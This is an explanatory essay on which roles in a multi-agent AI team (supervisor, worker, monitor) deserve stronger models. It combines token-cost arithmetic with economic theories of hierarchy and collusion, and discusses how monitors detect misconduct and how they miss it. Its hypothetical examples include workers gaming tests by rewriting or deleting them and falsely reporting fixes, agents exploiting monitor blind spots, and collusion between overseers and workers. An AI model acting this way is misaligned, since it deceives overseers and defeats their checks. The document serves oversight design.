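# Allocating model capability across supervisor, worker and monitor roles

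## The roles, the budget and what reliable oversight means

A multi-agent system is a group of AI models that work together on one task. The models are usually large language models, which read and write text. The software around them lets them act as agents that can open files, run commands, search the web or call another model. These teams range in size from two models to very large groups. Anthropic found in testing that one model could coordinate more than a thousand others (*Claude Fable 5.2*, product page, November 2026).

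Most teams have some kind of hierarchy, in which one model divides the work and gives instructions, other models carry it out, and somebody or something checks the result. The strongest models cost many times as much to run as the weakest, so whoever builds the team has to decide which roles get a strong model. Builders usually decide by what gives the best output for the money. Reliable oversight is a separate aim. It means that the people responsible for the team find out when an agent has made a mistake, or has done something it should not have done, before the damage spreads. The arrangement that gives the best output could make this harder.

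### A team that repairs a bug

Suppose a user reports that a program crashes whenever a settings file lacks a default value. The supervisor reads the report, guesses where the fault is and writes two or three small instructions, such as "find the function that loads the defaults and describe what it does". Workers read the code and report back. The supervisor turns their reports into a plan, a worker edits the code, and the supervisor either accepts the edit or sends it back with corrections. Finally, the project's test suite, a collection of small programs that check the software's behaviour, runs on the edited code.

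The setup so far follows a system that Liu built and tested on real bug reports from Python projects (*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, 2026). Its supervisor works from text alone and cannot open the project's files. Early versions could open them, and tended to conclude that somebody had already applied the fix.

The running example adds a monitor to Liu's design. The monitor reads the log of the worker's actions, and perhaps the worker's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers), and raises an alarm if it finds misconduct. For example, the worker might have deleted the failing test instead of repairing the code, or copied a password out of the settings file. The monitor doesn't give instructions or judge whether the repair is any good. A verifier judges the repair, and it can be another model or, in this team, the test suite.

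Other researchers divide the work similarly but use different names for the roles. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for teams that put different models in different roles. *FUTUREWEAVER* (Jung, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies how a team should spend a fixed budget. *ODSA* (2026) presents a method for solving hard problems by making many attempts, and *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) describes large groups of coding agents at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool.

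| Source | Supervisor | Worker | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | manager | worker | the manager, then the tests |
| Jiang and colleagues | planner | executor | verifier |
| Jung and colleagues | orchestrator | worker agent | critic or verifier agent |
| *ODSA* | orchestrator | worker | verifier, comparers |
| Lin | planner | worker | reviewer |
| Anthropic | lead agent | subagent | none named |

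Some systems fit these roles only loosely. The orchestrator in *ODSA* never attempts the problem itself, and its workers are fresh calls to the same model, so there is no capability gap (difference in general ability) between them. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reverses the hierarchy by having a cheap "executor" run the whole task and consult an expensive "advisor" when it gets stuck. The advisor can return a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, but it doesn't assign work.

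The checkers in the table look for bad work, so none of them is a monitor in the strict sense. At Cursor, people did the monitoring. Lin reports that after each run the team went through the code and the record of the run by hand, looking for cheating and shortcuts.

### The budget

Developers pay for language models by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. The cost of one role is the number of calls it makes, times the tokens in each call, times the price of a token. For a team with a supervisor (S), workers (W) and a monitor (M), the budget is

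C = (n_S × t_S × p_S) + (n_W × t_W × p_W) + (n_M × t_M × p_M) ≤ B

where n is the number of calls, t the tokens per call, p the price per token and B the most that the builder will spend. Jiang and colleagues use the same sum over roles, with separate prices for fresh input, output and cached input (text that the model has processed recently and need not process again). Jung and colleagues treat B as a hard stop. They add up the cost of every action, and when the total reaches the limit the system has to answer with whatever it has.

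The question matters because p varies so widely between models. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, eighty times the price of Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs $0.10 and $0.50 on prompts of ordinary length. The gap at OpenAI is narrower, with GPT-6 Astra costing five times as much as GPT-6 Sol. Caching also reduces the cost of running an agent, since an agent typically rereads its own history at every step. In a worked example from Anthropic, an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.58, or about $0.43 if most of the input comes from the cache.

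Some invented round numbers show what the formula does. Let the expensive model cost $10 per million tokens and the cheap one $1, ignoring the difference between input and output. For each bug the supervisor makes 5 calls of 2,000 tokens, the workers make 10 calls of 10,000, and the monitor makes 10 calls of 4,000, one for each worker call. The bill for a thousand bugs is then:

| Where the expensive model sits | Supervisor | Workers | Monitor | Total |
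|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $10 | $100 | $40 | $150 |
| Supervisor | $100 | $100 | $40 | $240 |
| Monitor | $10 | $100 | $400 | $510 |
| Workers | $10 | $1,000 | $40 | $1,050 |
| Everywhere | $100 | $1,000 | $400 | $1,500 |

With a limit of $550, the builder can afford a strong supervisor or a strong monitor, but not both, which would cost $600. The builder can't afford a strong worker. Upgrading the supervisor is cheap because it processes few tokens. The cost of upgrading the monitor depends on how much of the log it reads. Lin tried reviewers that saw a worker's full transcript, only its output, or only the finished code, and these choices change t_M a good deal. In Lin's experience, review generally costs much less than the work being reviewed.

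Measured token counts follow a similar pattern. In Liu's system, the manager made 3 to 7 calls per bug and used about 6,600 tokens of the strong model, while the workers ran 4 to 12 sessions and used about 60,000 tokens of the weak one. A strong model working alone used about 30,000 tokens. At those counts, the team is cheaper only if a strong token costs more than roughly 2.6 times as much as a weak one, a condition easily met at current prices. Jiang and colleagues found that executors cost a median of six times as much as planners.

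The role that uses the fewest tokens can still cost the most, though. Lin's agents rebuilt the SQLite database engine from its 835-page manual using four mixes of models, with runs costing between $1,339 and $10,565. Workers accounted for at least 69% of the tokens in every run. In the cheapest run, Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 did the work. The planner accounted for about two-thirds of that run's cost because the workers were so cheap.

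Lin's runs also show a weakness in the invented table, which holds token counts fixed when models change roles. When Claude Fable 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as planner, planning cost slightly less, even though Fable cost about twice as much per token, because it used fewer tokens. But the workers under Fable used several times as many tokens, and the whole run cost substantially more. A builder who prices each role separately will miss this increase in the workers' token use.

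One defence is to cap the number of calls. Anthropic's advisor tool lets users set a maximum number of consultations, each of which typically produces 400 to 700 tokens of advice. Liu limited the manager to three exploration tasks at a time after an early version issued 317 of them for a single bug and crashed the system. *ZEBRA* (2026) divides the budget by phase of work instead of by role. It uses a model to estimate how much planning, decomposing, implementing and refining would each gain from extra spending, and fixes the shares before work starts.

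### What counts as a stronger model

So far "strong" has meant little more than "expensive". Researchers measure capability mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of marking the answers. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. An index combines scores from several benchmarks into one number.

Capability indices are convenient but lose information. In September 2026, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted results for GPT-6 Astra from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Astra scored 61 on the firm's general Intelligence Index, level with the older GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1, but it was two points ahead of Sol on the firm's Coding Agent Index. The coding index is probably the better guide for a team that repairs bugs.

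Elo ratings, which come from chess, are based on a judge comparing two models' work on the same task and picking the better piece. The winner takes rating points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, and it corresponds to a chance of winning. Elo ratings and scores against a marking scheme can rank the same work differently. On a test of office tasks called AA-Briefcase, Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 a score of 66.1% against a marking scheme and Opus 5.5 a score of 61.2%, but Opus has the higher Elo rating, at 1800 to Fable's 1785.

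Neither measure is enough to decide which model should take which role. In January 2026 Cursor reported that different models excelled at different roles. It found that on very long tasks GPT-5.2 models kept their focus, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. A single number for the capability gap between supervisor and worker is therefore a simplification, though often a useful one.

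### Mistakes and misconduct

Oversight has to catch both mistakes and misalignment, which call for different remedies. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define a mistake as harm that an AI system causes without knowing that it will. Their example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They define misalignment as harm that the system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include instinct-like biases learned in training and harm that the model makes no effort to hide.

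In the bug team, a worker that misreads a function and breaks something else has made a mistake. A worker that rewrites the test so that it always passes, and then reports the bug as fixed, has probably committed misconduct. But it might have believed the test was out of date, and it may be impossible to tell from the log.

To reduce mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend ordinary safety engineering: testing, automatic checks on actions, gradual deployment, and more capable AI. Spending on a more capable worker is therefore one way to reduce mistakes, but it may not reduce misconduct, because a worker disposed to cheat on tests will cheat more effectively if it is more capable. For misconduct, they borrow from computer security and treat the model as a potentially hostile insider, so they recommend monitoring it and limiting what it can access.

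Two numbers describe how well a checker does either job. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags by mistake. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the monitor reads 1,000 worker sessions, 20 of which contain misconduct. It flags 16 of those 20, a true positive rate of 80%, and 49 of the 980 honest sessions, a false positive rate of 5%. Someone now has to look into 65 alarms, only 16 of which are real, even though these rates sound respectable.

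Neither rate is enough on its own to judge a monitor. For example, a monitor that flags every session has a perfect true positive rate. Researchers therefore often combine the two. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) multiplies the true positive rate by the share of good cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone, which for the monitor above gives 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a refinement of this score, under which a monitor that always flags or never flags gets zero.

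The choice of measure can change the apparent result. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares models given a hidden nudge towards some behaviour with models given an open instruction. In one setting, the monitor's true positive rate was 46 points higher with the open instruction, but the combined score was only 0.33 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor also flagged some models that had declined the instruction but mentioned it in their reasoning.

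Detection rates are also harder to forecast for misconduct than for mistakes. Mistakes do not adapt to the checker, so a true positive rate measured on past mistakes is a fair forecast for future ones of the same kind. But an agent that misbehaves knowingly may choose the moments and methods that the monitor is worst at, in which case the 80% in the example would be optimistic.

### Capability and trust

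A builder cannot tell from any benchmark or rating how a model will behave when it could gain from misconduct. Predicting that takes experience with the model, and people often have the least experience with the strongest model because it is the newest.

Suppose the bug team uses the strongest available model as its worker and a second copy as its monitor. If the model tends to cut corners and cover them up, the copy does too and may let the log pass. Safety researchers therefore speak of a "trusted model", one they judge unlikely to misbehave on purpose, often because it is too weak to plan and conceal anything elaborate or because they have tested it for longer. Even a developer who can afford a stronger monitor might choose a trusted one. But weakness is only a rough guide to trust, because developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which may pass on faults as well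 as skills.

The argument against a weak monitor is that it may not understand what it reads. Shah and colleagues use the working assumption that supervision gets harder as the capability gap widens. If a worker makes a harmless-looking edit that switches off a security check, a monitor that cannot follow the code will not flag it, however trustworthy the monitor is. The disagreement is therefore partly empirical, and depends on how much detection a developer loses by choosing the weaker monitor and how likely the stronger one is to fail to report a problem it noticed. If honest mistakes are the only worry, most of the argument for a weak monitor no longer applies, although a copy of the worker may still share its blind spots. Lin found that no single kind of reviewer caught everything, but that dissimilar reviewers, including ones running on different models, caught more together. Lin suspected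 that this contributed a lot to the quality of the runs, but did not measure the effect separately.

The supervisor also needs to be trustworthy, and a monitor that watches only the workers gives little protection against one that isn't. If the supervisor in the bug team writes a plan that leaves a security hole open, the worker's log will show only that the worker followed the plan.

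## Span-of-control models of the firm: where ability goes in a hierarchy

Management writers and economists were asking how many subordinates one person can direct, and who should be in charge of them, long before AI agents existed. The economists wrote their answers as models with explicit assumptions, so we can check which assumptions hold for language models. In some models, it is best to put the most able person at the top, because that person's ability affects everyone below. In others, a lot depends on how much the people at the bottom can do without help.

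### Counting relationships

The span of control is the number of subordinates one supervisor directs. In 1933 V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, tried to explain why large spans fail by counting the relationships a supervisor might have to keep track of. With n subordinates, there are n relationships between the supervisor and one subordinate, and n(n − 1) between subordinates, counting each direction separately. There are also n(2^(n−1) − 1) between the supervisor and a group of subordinates, counting each group once for every member who might take the lead. The total is n(2^(n−1) + n − 1), or 44 for four subordinates, 100 for five and 5,210 for ten. Graicunas concluded that a manager should have no more than four or five subordinates. The management writer Lyndall Urwick later set the limit at five or six subordinates whose work interlocks.

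No manager attends to 5,210 relationships, and other writers of the period allowed much wider spans in some jobs. Ralph Davis thought in 1951 that a shop-floor supervisor could manage up to 30 people. Urwick's qualification about interlocking work is the most relevant to AI. If the subordinates never deal with each other, only the first n relationships remain. Many agent teams work this way, with every message going through the supervisor, which is probably part of why one model could coordinate more than a thousand others in Anthropic's tests.

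Lera and Sornette (2019), in *A Theory of Discrete Hierarchies as Optimal Cost-Adjusted Productivity Organisations*, treat the same problem as a balance between the gains from working together and the losses from coordination. A group of N people produces μN^β, where μ measures productivity and β is above 1 if people achieve more together than separately. Coordination reduces this output by λN², because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. Net output is highest at N = (μβ/2λ)^(1/(2−β)). With β at 1.5, a value they take from research on open-source software projects, doubling μ makes the best group four times as large.

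Dividing a group of N people into subgroups that deal with each other through representatives cuts the amount of coordination needed from about N² to about N^(4/3), or from a million units to ten thousand for a thousand people. If only the bottom level produces anything and the levels above only coordinate, which is roughly how most agent teams work, the coordination model gives spans of about 3 to 20. But it treats everybody within a level as alike, so it can be used to work out how many people a supervisor should have but not who the supervisor should be.

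### Loss of control from layer to layer

Hubert's *Continuous-time incentives in hierarchies* (2020) traces the economists' version of the question to Frank Knight in 1921, and credits Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) with the first mathematical model of the best hierarchy. Williamson wanted to know why firms don't grow forever. A manager can direct only so many people, so a growing firm has to add layers of management, and each layer loses some of what the people at the top intend.

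Suppose that every manager directs s people, that the firm has n levels including the owner and the workers, and that a share a of the owner's intentions survives each step down. There are s^(n−1) workers, and the firm's output is

(a × s)^(n−1)

With a span of 5, four levels and a 90% survival rate, 125 workers produce as much as 91 perfectly directed workers would. At an 80% survival rate, they produce as much as 64 would.

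Finally, each rank in the model earns a fixed multiple of what the rank below earns, and the firm adds levels as long as doing so raises profit. The table shows an invented case in which a perfectly directed worker's output sells for 2, a worker's wage is 1, each rank earns 1.5 times as much as the one below, and the span of control is 5.

| Levels | Workers | Profit if 90% survives each step | Profit if 95% survives each step |
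|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 25 | 5.8 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 125 | 5.1 | 37.2 |
| 5 | 625 | −71 | 127 |
| 6 | 3,125 | −770 | 375 |
| 7 | 15,625 | −5,709 | 655 |
| 8 | 78,125 | −36,866 | −2,485 |

The firm's best size is 25 workers at 90% control and 15,625 at 95%. If the workers' own productivity rose by the same proportion (about 5.6%) instead, the best size would rise only from 25 to 125, because the productivity gain enters the calculation once and the gain in control enters at every level. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of better management, since a firm of seven levels would need 3,906 better managers.

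Williamson's argument for good management depends on compounding across levels, so it applies poorly to most AI agent teams, which have one supervisor directly over the workers. The first row of the same table shows this two-level case. Either a better supervisor or workers who are 5.6% more productive would raise profit from 2.5 to 3.0.

Williamson took *a* as given. Mookherjee (2009) notes in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a review of this literature, that the motivation came from psychology experiments in which people passed a message along a chain. Much of the information was lost on the way, although each person believed they had passed on everything important. The formal model doesn't specify the source of the loss, which could be honest misunderstanding or subordinates pursuing their own ends.

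In an extended version, a falls as the span widens, because a busy manager has less time for each subordinate. Williamson used the form a = e^(−ks²), where s is the span. If k is 0.004, 5 subordinates carry out about 90% of the manager's intentions, 10 carry out 67% and 15 carry out 41%. Ten subordinates therefore do the work of 6.7 perfectly directed people, and 15 do the work of only 6.1. In this version, larger firms have more levels and narrower spans, though Mookherjee suspects the result depends on the particular formula.

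Information also gets lost on its way up, which matters more for oversight than loss on the way down. If each level passes on 80% of the problems it hears about, 64% reach a chief two levels above the work, and about 51% reach a chief three levels above. A builder who adds a middle layer of AI supervisors so that the team can grow may get more output and know less about how the workers produced it.

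### How a supervisor's ability multiplies

Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz (1978) explained the loss as a result of people slacking when nobody is watching. In Mookherjee's account of their model, supervisors divide their working time equally among their subordinates. The more time a supervisor spends on a subordinate, the likelier the supervisor is to find out how much that person worked. Anyone found slacking loses pay for the missing time, and anyone not checked gets full pay, so people work harder when a check is more likely. Supervisors are checked from above in the same way. When a supervisor slacks, the workers below are checked less often, so they slack too.

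The need for supervision usually doesn't limit the size of a firm. If an owner can profitably supervise a certain number of workers, the owner can offer supervisors the same pay and the same chance of being checked, and they will work as hard as the workers did. Each supervisor can then run a copy of the original arrangement, and so on down the hierarchy. The exception, which Calvo and Wellisz stress, is a firm whose employees know when they are being watched and work only then. To get ten people to work 80% of the week, the firm needs eight weeks of supervision every week. The supervisors need another eight weeks from above, and so on up to the owner, who has only one week to give.

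For AI teams, the result supports spot checks that the agents cannot predict. It applies only if the workers respond to the chance of getting caught. An agent that knowingly misbehaves might respond, but one that makes honest mistakes would not. Mookherjee describes two later variants in which nobody can observe the supervisors' effort directly. In one, by Datta, the owner judges supervisors by inspecting their workers' output. In the other, by Tsumagari, supervisors have overlapping areas and the owner compares their reports. Both methods would be easy to implement in software.

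These employees were all identical, but a year later Calvo and Wellisz let them differ in ability and found that both employee quality and the wage per unit of effective work rise with rank. Sherwin Rosen (1982) gave the clearest explanation, which is that talent at the top "filters through the entire firm" along the chain of command and so raises output by more than the difference in talent.

A person should supervise if the gain per subordinate, times the number of subordinates, is greater than how much more that person would produce than an ordinary worker. Suppose a supervisor has ten workers who each produce 100 units. A better supervisor gives clearer instructions and makes each worker 5% more productive, which adds 50 units. If the same person were a worker instead and produced 30% more than the others, the team would gain only 30 units. With ten subordinates, a 5% gain per worker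 outweighs any personal advantage below 50%. With three, as in a small agent team, it outweighs only an advantage below 15%. With a hundred workers under a chief and ten supervisors, even a 1% gain per worker adds 100 units.

A better supervisor can raise output both by making each subordinate more productive and by managing more of them. Somebody who is 10% better at supervising may need less time for each subordinate, and so be able to manage a team about 10% larger. If each member of that team also produces 10% more, total output rises by about 21%. This is roughly why, in Rosen's model, better managers run more than proportionately larger firms, and why rewards at the top of large organisations can be very large even where differences in ability are modest.

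The argument rests on several assumptions:

- Whatever the supervisor does well has to reach every subordinate, which is true of a good plan for the whole task but less true of advice on one file.
- The workers have to be able to use better instructions. If a worker can't write the code at all, it doesn't help much that the supervisor has correctly located the bug.
- The workers also have to depend on the instructions. A strong worker that notices a bad plan and quietly repairs it breaks the multiplication.
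- Talent has to be a single quantity, so that the best worker would also be the best supervisor. Cursor's experience of different models suiting different roles counts against this.

The multiplication also applies to bad decisions. If a supervisor misunderstands the task or wants something the owner doesn't, this affects the whole team's work, and able workers make the effect larger. Rosen's argument, which is about output, supports putting the most capable person at the top only if that person is also trustworthy.

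Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined these lines of work in a model that jointly determines effort, wages, spans and the number of levels. Output is the number of workers multiplied by the effort at every level of the chain, from the chief down to the workers themselves. If the chief's effort is 0.95 of the maximum, the manager's 0.90 and the worker's 0.80, each worker delivers 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 68% of what is possible. Raising effort at any one level by a given percentage raises output by the same percentage. But with a span of 5, there is one chief for five managers and 25 workers, so the increase costs the firm least at the top. In Qian's optimal hierarchy, effort and wages fall from each level to the one below.

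Mookherjee objects to how Qian accounts for supervisors' effort. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, supervisors matter because they make the workers work. Qian includes that effect in the worker's own effort, then multiplies by the supervisors' effort as well, without saying what else supervisors do. If people can only work fully or not at all, everyone in the best hierarchy works fully, so the extra terms equal 1 and the firm's size again has no limit. In Qian's other case, where nobody can give full effort, the limit comes entirely from the unexplained terms.

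An AI supervisor also splits up the task and writes the instructions, so its quality plausibly affects the result directly, as Qian's formula requires. Only experiments can show whether the effect is multiplicative and how large it is.

### Passing up the hard cases

Luis Garicano's 2000 model leaves out slacking and treats a hierarchy as a way of sharing knowledge. Some problems come up often enough that every worker should learn to solve them. Teaching everyone to solve the rare ones would be wasteful, so a few experts learn those, and workers pass whatever they can't handle up to them. An expert's knowledge is worth acquiring because the expert uses it on the unusual cases of many workers.

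Let each worker meet one problem a day and solve a share F of them. The remaining 1 − F go to the expert, who spends a fraction h of a day on each. With n workers the expert is busy for n × h × (1 − F) of the day, and since the day can't be more than full, the largest number of workers that one expert can serve is

n = 1 / [h(1 − F)]

Suppose a question takes the expert half a day. Workers who solve 80% of their problems pass one in five to the expert, who can serve 10 of them. If the workers solve 90%, they pass on one in ten and the expert can serve 20. At 95%, the expert can serve 40. Each of these fairly small improvements in the workers doubles the span, because the span depends on the share of problems they can't solve, and that share halves each time.

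This is a good argument for better workers, and it gets stronger as the workers get better. Going from 50% to 60% raises the span only from 4 to 5. But under the same formula, an expert who answers in half the time also doubles the span. The formula leaves out how many of the hard problems the expert solves, which depends on the expert's knowledge. If a mistake on a rare problem would be very harmful, that number could matter more than the span.

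There is some evidence that hierarchies of this kind are productive. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard fitted a model of this type to the earnings and organisation of American lawyers, and estimated that working in hierarchies raises the lawyers' output by at least 30%. The estimate depends on the model, but they found that its main predictions generally matched who worked with whom and what they earned.

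Hierarchies also change what people choose to learn. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, found that low-skilled workers learn less, relative to others, than they would if everyone worked alone. Learning is less worthwhile for them when they can get help from above. This is a problem for oversight, because knowledge ends up concentrated in a few people and the others become less able to recognise a bad answer.

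The model also assumes that workers notice when they can't solve a problem and ask for help. Suppose one worker solves 80 of 100 cases and passes the other 20 to an expert, while a more confident worker also solves 80 but passes on only 10 and gets the other 10 wrong without noticing. The expert can serve twice as many of the confident workers. Measured by span and cost, this would look like an improvement, although a tenth of the work is now wrong and no expert has seen it. A builder who estimates F therefore has to count the cases the worker gets right. Counting the cases it doesn't pass on is easier, but includes the errors it didn't notice.

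### AI inside the firm's hierarchy

Economists have started to add AI to these models, mostly to study its effect on human jobs. Ide and Talamàs (2025) model AI systems as agents with a fixed level of knowledge in an economy of hierarchies like Garicano's. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, report that the outcome in that model depends on whether the AI can work by itself, as a "coworker", or can only advise people, as a "co-pilot". They object that models of this kind treat AI as an extra layer of knowledge that makes no errors.

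In Xu and colleagues' model, the AI sometimes gives wrong answers that look right. Somebody has to check its output, and people can check only what falls within their knowledge. The firm decides whether the AI works at the worker or expert level, and whether it does tasks alone (automation) or extends what a person can do (augmentation).

If AI automates the workers' tasks, the firm should hire fewer but more knowledgeable workers. They now check the AI's output and handle what it leaves undone, and whatever they can't judge goes to an expensive expert. Less knowledgeable workers are enough in the other three arrangements. When AI assists the workers, it supplies some of the knowledge they lack. When it replaces or speeds up the experts, expert help becomes cheaper, so it matters less if workers need it often.

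For a team of models, the automation result suggests that a cheap worker needs a checker that knows the subject well, placed close to the work. This conclusion depends especially on Xu and colleagues' assumption that a more capable AI doesn't automatically give fewer wrong answers. They assume this because some research has found that more advanced models can make as many such errors as weaker ones, or more. If stronger models did reliably make fewer, using a better worker would replace some of the checking.

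They also find that as the AI improves, the span of control first narrows and then widens in all four arrangements. When AI automates the workers' tasks, the firm at first needs fewer workers but about as many experts as before. Later, the remaining workers know more and send fewer questions to the experts, so each expert can serve more of them. In the other arrangements, the less knowledgeable workers at first send more questions up, until AI reduces the experts' workload enough for the span to widen. A builder who adds cheap agents at the bottom should perhaps expect the supervisor's workload to rise for a while.

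The evidence for this is indirect. Xu and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others, which found that employment of early-career workers fell by about 13% after 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of senior workers held steady or rose. This finding fits the model, but the research didn't measure span of control.

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, ask which agent, human or AI, should do a given task at each level of a firm. They compare costs after adding a penalty for risk, which for AI covers unreliable work, rule breaches and damage to the firm's reputation. With invented numbers, an AI that costs $1 per task with a $6 risk penalty totals $7, so the task goes to a person who costs $5 with a $1 penalty, for a total of $6. The agent with the lowest total gets the whole task unless the firm imposes another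 condition, such as a minimum share of human work. A small fall in AI's cost or risk can therefore cause an abrupt switch from human to AI.

Banerjee and colleagues also give conditions under which AI makes a firm flatter, with fewer levels and wider spans. The main condition is that a firm with more levels than would be best with human staff alone could always remove a level of management without raising its costs, which comes close to assuming that the firm gets flatter. Their model also leaves out how managers gather and pass on knowledge, and how hard cases reach them. It is therefore useful for working out the cost of filling a position, but not for working out how much a more capable supervisor would improve everyone else's work.

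### What changes when the staff are language models

In Rosen's model of the firm, each person can fill only one position. If the most talented employee becomes the chief, the firm gives up what they would have produced as a worker. A language model can fill every position in the team at once, so the builder can decide separately for each role whether the stronger model is worth its extra cost. Even a model that is expensive to train isn't scarce in the way a talented employee is, because the developer can spread the training cost over every use. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, the training cost per deployment falls as the number of deployments rises, although the cost of running the system remains.

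Copies of one model given similar work will also tend to get stuck at the same places, whereas human workers pass different questions up to their supervisor because they know different things. A supervisor could therefore answer a question once for all the copies, which amounts to a lower h in Garicano's formula. But Tsumagari's overlapping supervisors would be much less useful if they were copies too, because copies share blind spots.

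Token prices do only part of what wages do, because a language model doesn't work harder when its tokens cost more. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, and in Qian's, the firm uses pay to make people work, and Qian's firm has to double an employee's pay if it checks that employee half as often. The results about wages at different ranks therefore don't carry over to language models, and the results about effort carry over only if training has given the model some tendency that responds to checks.

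Price gaps between models can also be far larger than the pay gaps Williamson had in mind. His formula for the best number of levels works only if the pay ratio between ranks is smaller than the span. At the eighty-fold price gap between the most expensive and cheapest Claude models, a manager with a workload as light as that of the manager in Liu's system would cost nearly nine times as much as all its workers combined. At a ten-fold gap, the manager would cost about as much as the workers combined.

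Billing by the token also changes what Garicano's formula means. His expert is paid for the whole day, so the firm wants enough workers to keep the expert busy. A model costs nothing while it waits, and the builder can run several copies at once, so the relevant measure is the cost per case: the price of the worker's attempt plus (1 − F) times the price of asking the expert. If an attempt costs $0.10 and a question to the expert costs $1, a case costs $0.30 on average when F is 80%. Raising F to 90% saves $0.10 per case, so the better worker is worth using only if it costs less than twice as much per attempt. The case for strong workers is best when the questions go to a human. If each human answer costs $20, the same improvement saves $2 per case, and even a worker at twenty times the original price would pay for itself.

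The main limit on a supervisor model's span is how much it can read, rather than the length of a manager's working day. Its context window is the largest amount of text it can take in at once. With a window of 200,000 tokens, for example, a supervisor could read 100 reports of 2,000 tokens each, or five full transcripts of 40,000. If it reads in batches and keeps summaries, it has in effect added a layer, with the losses that Williamson described. Short reports allow a wide span but leave out most of what happened, and the worker chooses what to leave out. This trade-off is close to Williamson's extended model, in which each additional subordinate reduces control over all the others. A supervisor that only has to plan can probably work from short reports, but one that has to notice misconduct may need the transcripts, and so a much smaller team.

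Calvo and Wellisz also assume that supervisors report honestly what they find, which rules out collusion between a supervisor and a worker. A more capable supervisor will probably lose less through misunderstanding and notice more of what its workers do wrong, but the owner benefits from what the supervisor notices only if the supervisor reports it.

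## Principal, supervisor and agent: when to pay for a separate watcher

A supervisor who finds a problem may have reasons to keep quiet about it. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) modeled what this can cost a firm. In his model, the principal owns the work and pays for it, the agent does it, and the supervisor learns things about the agent that the principal can't see. The agent corresponds to the worker in an AI team, and the supervisor is closest to the monitor because it gives no instructions.

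### Buying silence

The worker chooses how hard to work, and the principal can't observe the choice. Everybody sees the outcome, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. The supervisor sees additional information and reports on it. In Tirole's example, a worker makes pieces for a factory, some of them faulty, and the principal knows only that they arrived. The supervisor, a production engineer, inspects a sample and reports how many were faulty.

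If the principal can see every payment, a flat wage is enough to keep the engineer honest, because the engineer earns the same whatever the report contains. The principal can then tie the worker's pay to the reported number of faults.

Payments that the principal can't see change this. Suppose a bad report would cost the worker $100. The worker would then pay the engineer any amount under $100 to keep quiet, and an engineer on a flat wage gains by agreeing. Tirole finds that if the engineer can always understate the faults, and the principal sees only the delivery, the principal does best not to hire the engineer.

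To prevent the deal, the principal has to outbid the worker, which here means paying the engineer $100 more for a bad report than for a good one. The bonus can be smaller if the worker pays in favours, as Tirole expects most hidden payments to be made. If a favour costs the worker $100 but is worth only $60 to the engineer, a bonus just above $60 is enough. But a bonus for bad reports is dangerous if the engineer can invent faults. Harsh penalties for the worker also have a drawback, because doubling what the worker loses from a bad report doubles what the worker will pay to suppress it.

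Tirole gives fairly little direct evidence of collusion. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of the French tobacco monopoly and a Paris accounting agency, where foremen mostly sided with their employees and management found it very hard to learn what went on in the workshops. Long relationships make collusion easier, and Tirole thinks this is one reason firms use outside consultants and governments move civil servants around. He also thinks it explains why organisations so often make middle managers follow impersonal rules.

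A supervisor can collude without lying. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a form of collusion in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop looking. This is probably harder to discover afterwards, because the supervisor never had a finding to suppress.

### The deterrence condition

A watcher can also prevent misconduct by making it a bad bet. Strausz (2005), in *Timing of Verification Procedures*, derives the condition for this in a few lines. The worker earns t_w normally and t_s if the principal finds shirking. Honest work costs the worker e in effort. The principal checks with probability γ, and a check always reveals shirking. Working is then worth t_w − e, and shirking is worth (1 − γ)t_w + γt_s. The worker does at least as well by working if

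γ × (t_w − t_s) ≥ e

The chance of detection times the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from misconduct. If shirking saves the worker $10 and getting caught costs $100, the principal has to check at least one time in ten.

Real monitors miss things and accuse honest workers. Call the true positive rate d, the false positive rate f, the penalty P and the gain from misconduct g. An honest worker now expects to lose γ × f × P to false alarms, while a dishonest one expects to lose γ × d × P, so honesty pays if

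γ × (d − f) × P ≥ g

A false alarm weakens deterrence because a worker who may be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating. If a monitor catches 80% of misconduct and flags 5% of honest sessions, the difference between the two rates, d − f, is 0.75. With a penalty ten times the gain from cheating, that monitor needs to read about 13% of sessions to deter it. A weaker monitor that catches 30%, with the same false alarm rate, needs to read 40%. The weaker monitor is therefore cheaper to run if it costs less than a third as much per session, and prices often differ by much more than that.

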